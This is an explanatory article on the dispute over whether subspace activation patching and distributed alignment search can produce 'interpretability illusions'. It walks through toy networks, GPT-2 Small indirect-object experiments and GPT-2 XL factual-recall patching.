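# The dispute over interpretability illusions in subspace activation patching

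## Activation patching, subspaces and distributed alignment search

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. One of its main tools is activation patching, also called interchange intervention. Researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its internal activation with the value from a run on another input, and observe the output. A dispute that began in 2023 concerns what a successful patch proves when it replaces only part of an activation. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that such a patch can change the output as expected by activating a pathway the network does not normally use, so its success does not show that the patched part carries the concept being studied. They called these cases illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*,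 Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that the cases simply reflect how networks represent information, and that the experimental evidence for them was weak.

### From components to directions

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which part of the model supplies the city. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the patch in three steps:

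1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Store the activation, a vector of numbers, that one chosen component computes during that run.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the component's own.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the change cannot come from the sentence's form or language. This example uses full patching, which swaps the entire activation at the chosen place.

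Full patching treats a component as a unit, but a component often holds several pieces of information. Looking at individual neurons does not solve this problem, because a single neuron can play a part in many concepts. Paul Smolensky and other researchers argued in the 1980s that networks store concepts as patterns across many neurons. Much recent work supports a version of that idea, in which concepts seem to lie along directions in the space of activations, or in small subspaces spanned by a few directions. Directions form a continuum, so a researcher cannot try them all one by one, as they could with neurons.

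Subspace patching changes an activation only along chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length one, the patch from prompt A into prompt B is

patched act_B = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

The product v·act_A measures how far the activation on prompt A extends along v. The patch gives B's activation that same extent along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Patching a larger subspace means doing this for each of several perpendicular directions.

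For the patch to work, the two prompts' activations must differ along the direction v, since otherwise the patch changes almost nothing. Moving along v must also affect the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that varies between prompts but has no effect on the output and one that could affect the output but hardly varies.

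Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which patching a neuron fails and patching a direction succeeds. Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each of which is 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

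The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. We can try to overwrite p alone in a run on p = 0, q = 1 by patching in activations from a run on p = 1, q = 1. If the patch replaces only p, the output should become "true". Patching the neuron h1 fails because the hidden layer spreads the value of p over both neurons. The patch raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 but leaves h2 at 0.94, so the total is −0.26. Patching along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) changes both neurons. The two runs differ by exactly 1 along v, so the hidden activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), the total is 0.08, and the output becomes "true".

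### Distributed alignment search

Anyone can find v by inspecting the weights of a network this small, but nobody knows the direction in advance in a trained language model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses gradient descent to look for it.

The researcher starts with a high-level causal model, a short program with named intermediate variables that might describe what the network does. For each training example, DAS takes two inputs, a base and a source. It runs the program on the base input with one intermediate variable set to its value on the source input, and uses the program's output as the target. In the network, DAS multiplies the base activation by a rotation matrix, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts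 the rotation matrix, which determines the subspace to patch, to reduce the cross-entropy loss between the network's output and the target. The network's weights stay fixed.

The researcher still has to make some choices, including which layer to search and how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns the number of dimensions.

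Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the program's prediction. In one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%. The best assignment of those variables to groups of neurons, found by brute force, reached 60%.

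Another experiment in the same paper shows that a perfect IIA doesn't settle what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second". But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so what looked like a representation of entailment was a pair of word representations.

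Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. It also shows that DAS can find structure to exploit in a large enough space, even when the network has learned nothing.

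The training loss and IIA both depend only on the network's output. The dispute is about how a patch produces that output inside the network, which neither one measures.

### The parts of GPT-2 that matter here

Most of the contested experiments use GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. At each token position the model keeps a running sum of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP, which works on each position separately. The MLP expands its input into 3,072 hidden activations. A matrix called W_out, the down-projection, then compresses these to 768 numbers, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

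W_out maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so its nullspace has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. Changing the hidden activations along any nullspace direction leaves the MLP's output, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. The directions perpendicular to the nullspace make up the row space, and hidden activations can influence the rest of the model only through it. Every direction v in the hidden space is the sum of a nullspace part and a row-space part. Activations along the nullspace part can still vary from prompt to prompt, because the hidden activations can contain information that W_out does not pass on.

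### Indirect object identification

The main test case is a sentence-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should produce "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and traced how GPT-2 Small does it. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. This equals the log-odds between the two names. Over 100,000 examples, the logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

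Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Heads in the earlier layers detect that a name has occurred twice. Four "S-Inhibition" heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, move that information to the last token position and write it into the residual stream. "Name Mover" heads in later layers attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. The S-Inhibition signal steers their attention away from the repeated name. The three main Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10. Backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones, extend to layer 11.

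The S-Inhibition signal carries two pieces of information: which name is repeated, and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. Randomizing the name information while keeping the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position while keeping the name lowered it to −0.99, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than the name does. It is also a natural target for subspace patching. It takes only two values, so a single direction might carry it, and patching an entire head can disturb the name information as well.

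The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between the heads that write this signal and the heads that read it. It receives a residual stream that already contains the position information, and it could add to that stream before the Name Movers act. Yet it seems to do little for the task. When Wang and colleagues disabled each MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with an average, only disabling the one in layer 0 had a large effect. Disabling all the later MLP layers together did push the logit difference down to −1.1, so their evidence shows only that no single later MLP layer matters much. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer 8 MLP because it would be surprising to find a direction there that appeared to control the position signal.

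Makelov and colleagues patch between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". In the original sentence, the position signal amounts to "avoid the second name". Patching in the signal from the reversed sentence changes this to "avoid the first name", so the Name Movers should attend to John and the model should give the wrong answer. To find directions that do this, they trained DAS to raise the score of the wrong name relative to the correct one, without using any knowledge of the circuit.

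They scored each patch by its fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before the patch)

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch did not change the model's preference between the two names. A patch that cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 1.78 has an FLDD of 50%, and it lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1. At 100% the model favours neither name. Above 100% the preference has typically reversed, and a negative value means that the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name. IIA on this task counts only complete reversals, so a patch that halves the logit difference on every prompt has an FLDD of 50% and an IIA of zero. The two sides interpret such results very differently.

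### The papers and their authors

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman introduced DAS in March 2023. Later that year, Lange, Makelov and Nanda posted an early version of their argument on the forum LessWrong and thanked Geiger for discussions throughout the project. Their full preprint followed on 28 November 2023. The five creators of DAS wrote the reply, dated 23 January 2024, with Jing Huang and Aryaman Arora. They thanked Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft.

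Makelov and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in Vienna in May 2024. By then Geiger had joined as a fourth author, so he had put his name both to a paper with "illusion" in its title and to a reply that rejects that label. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues warn about "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions and add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

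## How patching one direction can activate an unused pathway

A direction v that carries a concept the model uses meets both conditions for a successful patch because the model stores the concept there and later reads it. The direction that Makelov and colleagues warn about instead combines two unrelated directions, each of which meets only one condition.

One of these is causally disconnected, which means that no change in the activation along it, however large, alters the output. Every direction in the nullspace of W_out is an example. The other direction is dormant. The activation along it is nearly the same for every prompt in the dataset, so swapping values between prompts hardly ever changes the output, but a value outside that narrow range would. If both directions have length one and are perpendicular, their equal mixture is

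v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Makelov and colleagues call v an illusory direction.

### What the patch does to the MLP's output

Suppose a researcher patches from prompt A into prompt B along v, in the hidden activations of an MLP layer. Let D be the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction:

D = v_disconnected·act_A − v_disconnected·act_B

The prompts do not differ along the dormant direction, so they differ by D/√2 along v, and the patch adds (D/√2)v to the activation on B. W_out then maps the disconnected half of v to zero. The dormant half remains, with its own factor of 1/√2, so the MLP's output becomes

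W_out·act_B + ½ D (W_out·v_dormant)

The second term is new. Its size comes from D, a difference that normally has no effect on the output, and it points in a direction along which the MLP's output normally hardly varies between these prompts.

Patching along either half of v alone does not change the model's output. Patching along v_disconnected changes the activation by D, but W_out removes the change, and along v_dormant there is almost no difference to copy. Patching both halves as a two-dimensional subspace also leaves the output unchanged, because it sets each half separately to its value on A. Patching along v alone does change the output, because it leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, including the difference between the two halves. It can therefore change their sum only by moving both by the same amount, which pushes the dormant half out of its usual range.

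*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the entire layer also leaves the dormant part at its usual value. So if nothing else in the layer matters for the task, patching one direction has an effect that patching the entire layer doesn't.

An equal mixture of the two directions gives the strongest effect. If v is cos α·v_disconnected + sin α·v_dormant, the patch picks up D cos α, and a fraction sin α of that goes into the dormant direction. The shift along v_dormant is therefore D cos α sin α, which peaks at D/2 when α is 45 degrees. A search such as DAS, which maximises the effect on the output, should therefore tend towards a roughly equal mixture.

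*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that this kind of patch never moves an activation by more than the distance between the two original activations, so it can activate the pathway without producing unusually large values. The size of the change therefore can't be used to detect that the pathway has been activated.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

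h = x(1, 0, 1)
y = (0, 2, 1)·h

The hidden activation on input x is (x, 0, x), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit holds x but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third unit passes x from the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues treat it as the faithful direction, the one that represents x as the network uses it.

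Now patch from another input, x′, into x along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden activations differ by (x′ − x)/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)
y = 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

Patching the third unit gives the same output, but here the third unit still holds x. The second unit, which is normally silent, supplies the whole change. The match is exact only because that unit's weight of 2 makes up for the factor of ½ in the derivation. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the possible patches give these results:

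| What the patch replaces | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

No input to the network produces the activation (3, 2, 1), since the second unit is 0 on every input.

### Why MLP layers should contain such directions

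Makelov and colleagues built the toy network with a disconnected unit and a dormant unit. They argue that a trained MLP layer will also have both kinds of direction whenever two other components pass information around it. Suppose an early attention head writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction r, and a later head reads it. The residual stream carries the feature between the two heads, so the later head can get it without any contribution from the MLP layers in between.

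The MLP could still write along r. Makelov and colleagues found that W_out in GPT-2 Small has full rank, with almost all its singular values well above zero, so for every direction in the residual stream, some hidden direction can write to it. For r, one such hidden direction is W_out⁺r, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out. Moving the hidden activation along W_out⁺r adds a multiple of r to the residual stream, and the later head responds as if the feature had changed. If the MLP plays no part in the task, the activation along this hidden direction should hardly vary with the feature, which makes the direction dormant.

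The large nullspace of W_out leaves ample room for a disconnected direction, but the MLP layer must also contain the feature. The layer receives the feature because it reads the residual stream after the early head has written to it. The MLP's input matrix has full rank, so it preserves the information, but the nonlinear function that follows, GELU, could destroy it.

Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on web text and compared the geometry of the activations before GELU with that of their nullspace part afterwards. For each layer, they took 250,000 sets of four activations, split each set into two pairs, calculated the difference within each pair, and took the dot product of the two differences. The dot products before GELU predicted those afterwards with an R² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except layer 0. Makelov and colleagues also proved that if the dot products changed only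 by a constant factor, a flat boundary could also separate, in the nullspace afterwards, any two groups of activations that one separates before GELU.

They also tested how much of the residual stream a linear model could recover from the hidden activations. Regressions predicting the residual stream's projection onto a random direction explained 71% of the variance on average. They also trained a classifier to detect whether a random vector had been added to the residual stream or subtracted from it. Its mean accuracy was 99.6% when the vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation, and 83% when it was a thousandth as long. These tests used all the hidden activations, so the comparison of dot products is more direct evidence about the nullspace.

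In the conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues call the argument informal and say they do not prove it. The proof about separability assumes an exact relationship that holds only approximately in measurements. If the argument holds, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction that appears to control the feature, whatever the layer computes. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that all these layers take part, since the circuits researchers have found usually involve few components. They also found such a direction for the IOI task in an MLP with random weights.

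### Removing the nullspace part

To test whether a direction v works by activating a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues split it into its nullspace and row-space parts, then patch along the row-space part alone. If v does work this way, the effect should disappear or shrink greatly, as it did for the direction they found in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against this mechanism. They also compare how much the activations differ between prompts along each part.

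Wu and colleagues object that even the toy network's faithful direction fails this test. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit splits as follows:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part lies in the nullspace, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the second lies in the row space. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the two hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.8. Wu and colleagues therefore add 0.8·(0, 0.4, 0.2), or (0, 0.32, 0.16), to the hidden activation. This raises the output by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the increase of 4 produced by patching the third unit itself.

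A calculation that appears in neither paper shows that this figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. The length enters the formula twice, so the patch moves the activation only 0.45², or 20%, as far as a vector of length one would. Rescaled to length one, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output rises by 3.2 + 0.8 = 4, which is the full effect.

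Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the subspace spanned by the row-space part, which does not depend on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts. Rescaling lengthens the row-space part, which strengthens the patch along it and closes the gap. Wu and colleagues instead argue that rescaling would make the faithful direction look even more illusory, because both parts have length less than one.

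The correction does not vindicate the test in the toy network, however. The row-space part of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and the same calculation gives:

| Direction | Output with the row-space part unscaled | Output with it rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, where the faithful one does worse, and both pass with rescaling. The test cannot distinguish them because the network has a single output, so its row space has only one dimension. Removing the nullspace part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), which is not dormant because the activation along it varies with x.

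The toy network is a poor model of the MLP case in one respect. As *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, patching the toy's illusory direction has exactly the same effect as full patching. But patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP has a much larger effect than patching the entire MLP.

The toy network resembles the MLP case more closely if we treat its first two units as one component and the third as a path around it. Patching the whole component then leaves the output at 1. The component's output weights are (0, 2), so its nullspace is the first unit and its row space is the second. Removing the nullspace part of the illusory direction leaves only the second unit, which is always 0, so the patch has no effect at any scale. If we treat the third unit as its own component, it has no nullspace part to remove, so patching it keeps its full effect. The test now distinguishes the two directions,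 but only because we chose beforehand how to group the units.

The test could also miss related cases. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes patches that combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The first direction need not lie in the nullspace, because it can encode a feature that the model uses elsewhere but not for the task at hand. Removing the nullspace part of the patch may therefore leave that direction in place. Other evidence would have to show that the two directions are unrelated, such as knowing that they encode independent properties like grammatical number and gender.

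### Geometry and the choice of basis

Wu and colleagues' wider objection, which does not depend on their 20% figure, is that a faithful direction can have a large nullspace part. A network's inputs can produce only some of the activations that its hidden layer could hold. In the toy network, these natural activations lie on the line along (1, 0, 1). Training does not force this natural variation to be perpendicular to the nullspace of the weights that follow, and in general it won't be. In the toy network, 90% of the squared length of every natural activation lies in the nullspace of the output weights. Wu and colleagues agree that MLP layers will often contain the directions that Makelov and colleagues describe, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

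This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely for having a large nullspace part. It is a weaker objection to the rescaled test, because a direction with a large nullspace part can still pass if its row-space part varies enough with the concept. In the MLP case, Makelov and colleagues object that the row-space part hardly varies, so the patch depends on variation that W_out would normally discard.

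A more difficult problem is that the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. Its hidden layer can be rotated so that the illusory direction becomes one of three new perpendicular axes, which gives each role to a different direction:

| Role | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries x to the output | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
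| Disconnected | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −2)/√6 |
| Dormant | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1)/√3 |

The network computes the same function with either set of axes. On the rotated axes, x reaches the output through the direction that looked illusory before. The original third unit is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, with coefficients of about −0.82 and 0.58, so by the same reasoning it now looks illusory.

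Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which keeps the third unit and replaces the first two with their sum and difference. The three new directions contribute x, −x and x to the output. In this description, the network copies its input in two ways, and a third contribution cancels one of the copies. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes that copy but not the contribution that normally cancels it. In their view, more than one high-level description fits the network. Patching additional directions could rule out some descriptions, but Wu and colleagues expect several fully correct ones to remain for a sufficiently complex model.

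Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP layer might likewise contain two meaningful signals that cancel. This is somewhat plausible, since researchers have seen partial cancellation between attention heads. But Makelov and colleagues doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. They also note that their argument for illusory directions depends on what the residual stream carries past the layer, and hardly at all on what the layer has learned.

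Makelov and colleagues respond to the rotation problem by arguing that a real model has boundaries that the toy network lacks. In GPT-2, the third unit corresponds to the position signal that attention heads write into the residual stream, and the first two units correspond to directions inside an MLP layer. A rotation that made the MLP direction look faithful would have to mix the activations of these separate components. Makelov and colleagues object to this mixing because heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. Tasks that manipulate names or other text in the prompt rely mostly on attention heads, while researchers have mainly linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. They admit that without these boundaries, calling the MLP direction illusory would be "much more tenuous". Their argument depends on evidence about what the components of trained models do,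 because the algebra alone cannot justify the boundaries.

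## The GPT-2 experiments and the objections to them

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for GPT-2 Small's position signal at the last token, both in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the S-Inhibition heads that write the signal and the Name Movers that read it. In each, DAS found a direction that shifted the model's answers on new sentences. Makelov and colleagues argued that only the residual direction carries the signal, and reported a similar problem with factual recall in a larger model. Wu and colleagues disputed the evidence from both experiments.

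### Two directions for one signal

Makelov and colleagues built their sentences from 216 names, 144 objects, 75 places and three templates. They held out one template and half of the names, objects and places for testing. In half of the training pairs, both sentences contained the same two names. In the other half, all four names differed, so a direction that merely copied a name from one sentence into the other would have failed. Training on more than several hundred pairs hardly changed the results.

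They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what remained. For the MLP direction, the disconnected part is the part in the nullspace of W_out. The residual stream has no exact equivalent, because the attention heads in later layers together read every direction in it. As a substitute, Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that the three main Name Movers read through their query matrices, and treated the other 576 as disconnected. On the test sentences, they obtained these results:

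| What the patch replaces | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Full MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves much as the mechanism predicts. It loses most of its effect without its nullspace part, though the 13.5% that remains shows that the row-space part is only approximately dormant. Patching the full MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction's nullspace and row-space parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the strongest effect. Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention. This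 contribution differed only weakly between the two name orders before the patch, but strongly and in the opposite direction after it.

One dimension might be too few to capture how the MLP represents position, so they repeated the search with 100 dimensions, and the FLDD rose to 62%. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its nullspace and row-space parts and patched the resulting 200 dimensions. With the two parts set separately, the FLDD fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure barely changed the FLDD, from 190% to 200%.

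The residual direction also passed tests that did not depend on the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues calculated, without DAS, the direction in the residual stream that most shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Among the attention heads, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the DAS direction for the two name orders. Earlier components also cannot bypass the patch at the last token, because everything they contribute there is already in the residual stream. The row-space test is weaker evidence here than in the MLP, because other heads may read the dimensions it treats as disconnected.

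Patching the residual direction has a larger effect than patching the full residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. A larger effect than full patching therefore isn't enough to distinguish the direction that Makelov and colleagues reject from the one they accept. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, learned directions often have a larger effect than full patching.

### Is the MLP idle, or do its signals cancel?

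Patching the full MLP measures only the layer's net effect. The layer may take no part in the task, or it may contain two position signals whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues point out that the disconnected and dormant directions can be recombined into exactly such a pair:

v₊ = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2
v₋ = (v_disconnected − v_dormant) / √2

If two prompts differ by D along the disconnected direction alone, the difference along v₊ contributes ½ D (W_out·v_dormant) to the layer's output, as in the earlier derivation, and the difference along v₋ contributes the same amount with a minus sign. Full patching changes both, so the contributions cancel and the output stays the same. Patching along v₊ alone adds only the first contribution. Since both descriptions fit the same activations and weights, no patch inside the layer can show which is correct.

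Makelov and colleagues doubt that strong signals would cancel so exactly, so they tested whether the direction depends on anything the layer has learned. They gave an MLP random weights, scaled to make its outputs about as large as those of the real layer 8 MLP, and trained DAS on its hidden activations. Replacing the real MLP with this one might have made GPT-2 produce nonsense, so they kept the real one and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction that lowered the logit difference more than the original MLP direction did.

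Training cannot have put two balanced position signals into random weights, so the result shows that such a direction can exist because the layer sits between components that pass the signal around it. This removes the main reason for thinking that the trained layer contributes, which was that DAS had found a direction there. The trained layer may still contribute, since a layer that did could contain the same kind of direction.

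Wu and colleagues do not think the experiments establish the effect in real language models. They would regard the effect, if established, as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two sides disagree less here than their vocabulary suggests, since Makelov and colleagues agree that the MLP could write the position signal. The direction shows how an intervention can steer the model, but it is poor evidence about where the Name Movers normally get the signal. This holds even if the layer contains two signals that cancel, because its net contribution is still zero.

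### Does an IIA of 4% count as a finding?

Wu and colleagues ran the IOI experiment themselves, training on 200 pairs and testing on an unseen template. In layer 8 they obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations, about the same as Makelov and colleagues had. The two groups disagree about how to interpret the 4%. Wu and colleagues read it as "a failure to find any relevant structure", because GPT-2 gives the correct name in 91.6% of the sentences and because IIA was around 85% in their earlier study of the language model Alpaca, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. On this reading, DAS was not misleading, because its score was low where there was nothing to find.

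They also object to FLDD, which makes the MLP direction look much more successful. Suppose a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495, and a patch lowers the correct name's probability to 0.5025. The log-odds fall from 0.02 to 0.01, an FLDD of 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The arithmetic is right, but GPT-2 is far from this case on most of the test sentences. Its average log-odds are about 3.5, which is odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Counting only the two names, an FLDD of 46.7% on a sentence with this preference lowers the probability of the correct one from 97% to 87%, a substantial change but not enough to reverse the answer. The example still shows that FLDD means little unless researchers also report the original logit difference, and that a few sentences where this difference is very small can distort the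 average.

Makelov and colleagues defend FLDD by arguing that several components usually share a signal, as the four S-Inhibition heads do here, so changing one may not reverse the answer even if it matters. Changing three components with effects as large as the MLP direction's would reverse it.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this defence. They trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head had an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition heads. Yet when Wu and colleagues searched all the heads in the layer together, leaving out one at a time, IIA fell most without head 6 or head 10. Even those two heads together reached less than 20%, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the signal jointly. But if a head that helps carry the signal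 can have an IIA of 0%, an IIA of 4% cannot show that the MLP direction has no effect worth explaining.

Their objection still matters in practice. A researcher who compared the two places by IIA would have chosen the residual stream and ignored the MLP. The MLP direction mainly misleads someone looking for partial contributions from single components, which is a common aim in circuits research.

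Another result in the reply fits the mechanism. DAS reached an IIA of 0% on the MLP inputs and outputs in every layer, including layer 8, where it reached 4% on the hidden activations. W_out removes the disconnected variation from the MLP's output, so a search there cannot exploit it. However, the difference is only four percentage points, and IIA would miss partial effects at all of these locations.

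### What activation patterns can show

Makelov and colleagues also plotted how far the activations extend along the two parts of the MLP direction. The nullspace part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part did, which they took to confirm that the nullspace part drives the effect. Wu and colleagues object that such plots show only correlations. They cite work on explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, in which Jing Huang and others found that a neuron can respond strongly to a concept and still have little or no effect when the model uses that concept.

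The objection is sound in general, and it would be decisive if the plots were the only evidence. In this experiment, though, the plots only need to show that the disconnected part varies with the name order, because the causal evidence comes from the patches.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In their other experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to change facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls correctly. They chose 40 pairs of facts from the CounterFact dataset, five for each of eight relations. A pair might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched an MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the landmark's name, aiming to make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair to favour the new answer over the old one, and repeated this across the model's layers.

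The patches very often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the nullspace part of the direction, and patching the full MLP activation had a negligible effect on the preference between the two answers. The IOI experiment showed the same pattern in a weaker form, with a partial shift instead of complete reversals. The weak effect of full patching shows that the layer's normal activation for the Colosseum is not enough to produce "Rome", while a patch along one learned direction is. The layer could still hold part of the fact, because several layers may share it.

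ROME (rank-one model editing), a method by Kevin Meng and others, changes a fact in a model's weights. Peter Hase and others had found that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and the same mechanism may explain why. ROME replaces W_out in one MLP layer with W_out + abᵀ, which adds the vector a to the layer's output, scaled by the dot product of b and the hidden activation. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction v, from one prompt's activation into another's, there is an edit of this kind that gives the same MLP output at that token. The vector a is a multiple of W_out·v, and b can be any vector whose dot product with the original activation is 1. The edit applies at every token and the patch at only one, but in practice the two changed the model's answers almost equally often. Makelov and colleagues also approximated real ROME edits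 by changing the activation along a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35, and it stopped working when they removed the nullspace part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, provided that the layer's activations identify the subject and W_out can write something that leads to the new answer. Activating an unused pathway is acceptable for an editing method, since its purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored.

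### Training and testing on one pair

Wu and colleagues reject the design of the factual recall experiment. DAS learns parameters, so researchers should train it on many examples and test it on others. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the patch would confirm only a trivial high-level causal model. With only one pair, the training target is always the source prompt's answer, so the implied model returns that answer whatever the question. Any network that gives the answer fits this model. Many directions could probably achieve a near-perfect score, and none would explain how the network recalls facts. A direction that also worked for other landmarks would be evidence for a more interesting model, such as one with a variable for the landmark's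 location.

This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a test of DAS in normal use. The conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper adds support for it, reporting a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the nullspace part of each learned direction and the difference between the two subjects' activations. Any two subjects have some such difference, so the search could use whatever distinguished these two prompts without finding anything that represents location in general.

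However, overfitting and the dormant pathway are compatible explanations. With one pair to fit, DAS can easily find a direction that changes the answer. The effect is lost when the nullspace part of that direction is removed, which shows that the direction works through the dormant pathway. The conference version's remark that overfitting to a small dataset strengthens the effect fits this account.

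Overfitting to particular sentences cannot explain the IOI result, because the direction still had an FLDD of 46.7% on names, objects, places and a template absent from the DAS training data. The objection about low IIA does not apply to factual recall, where patching did change the answers.

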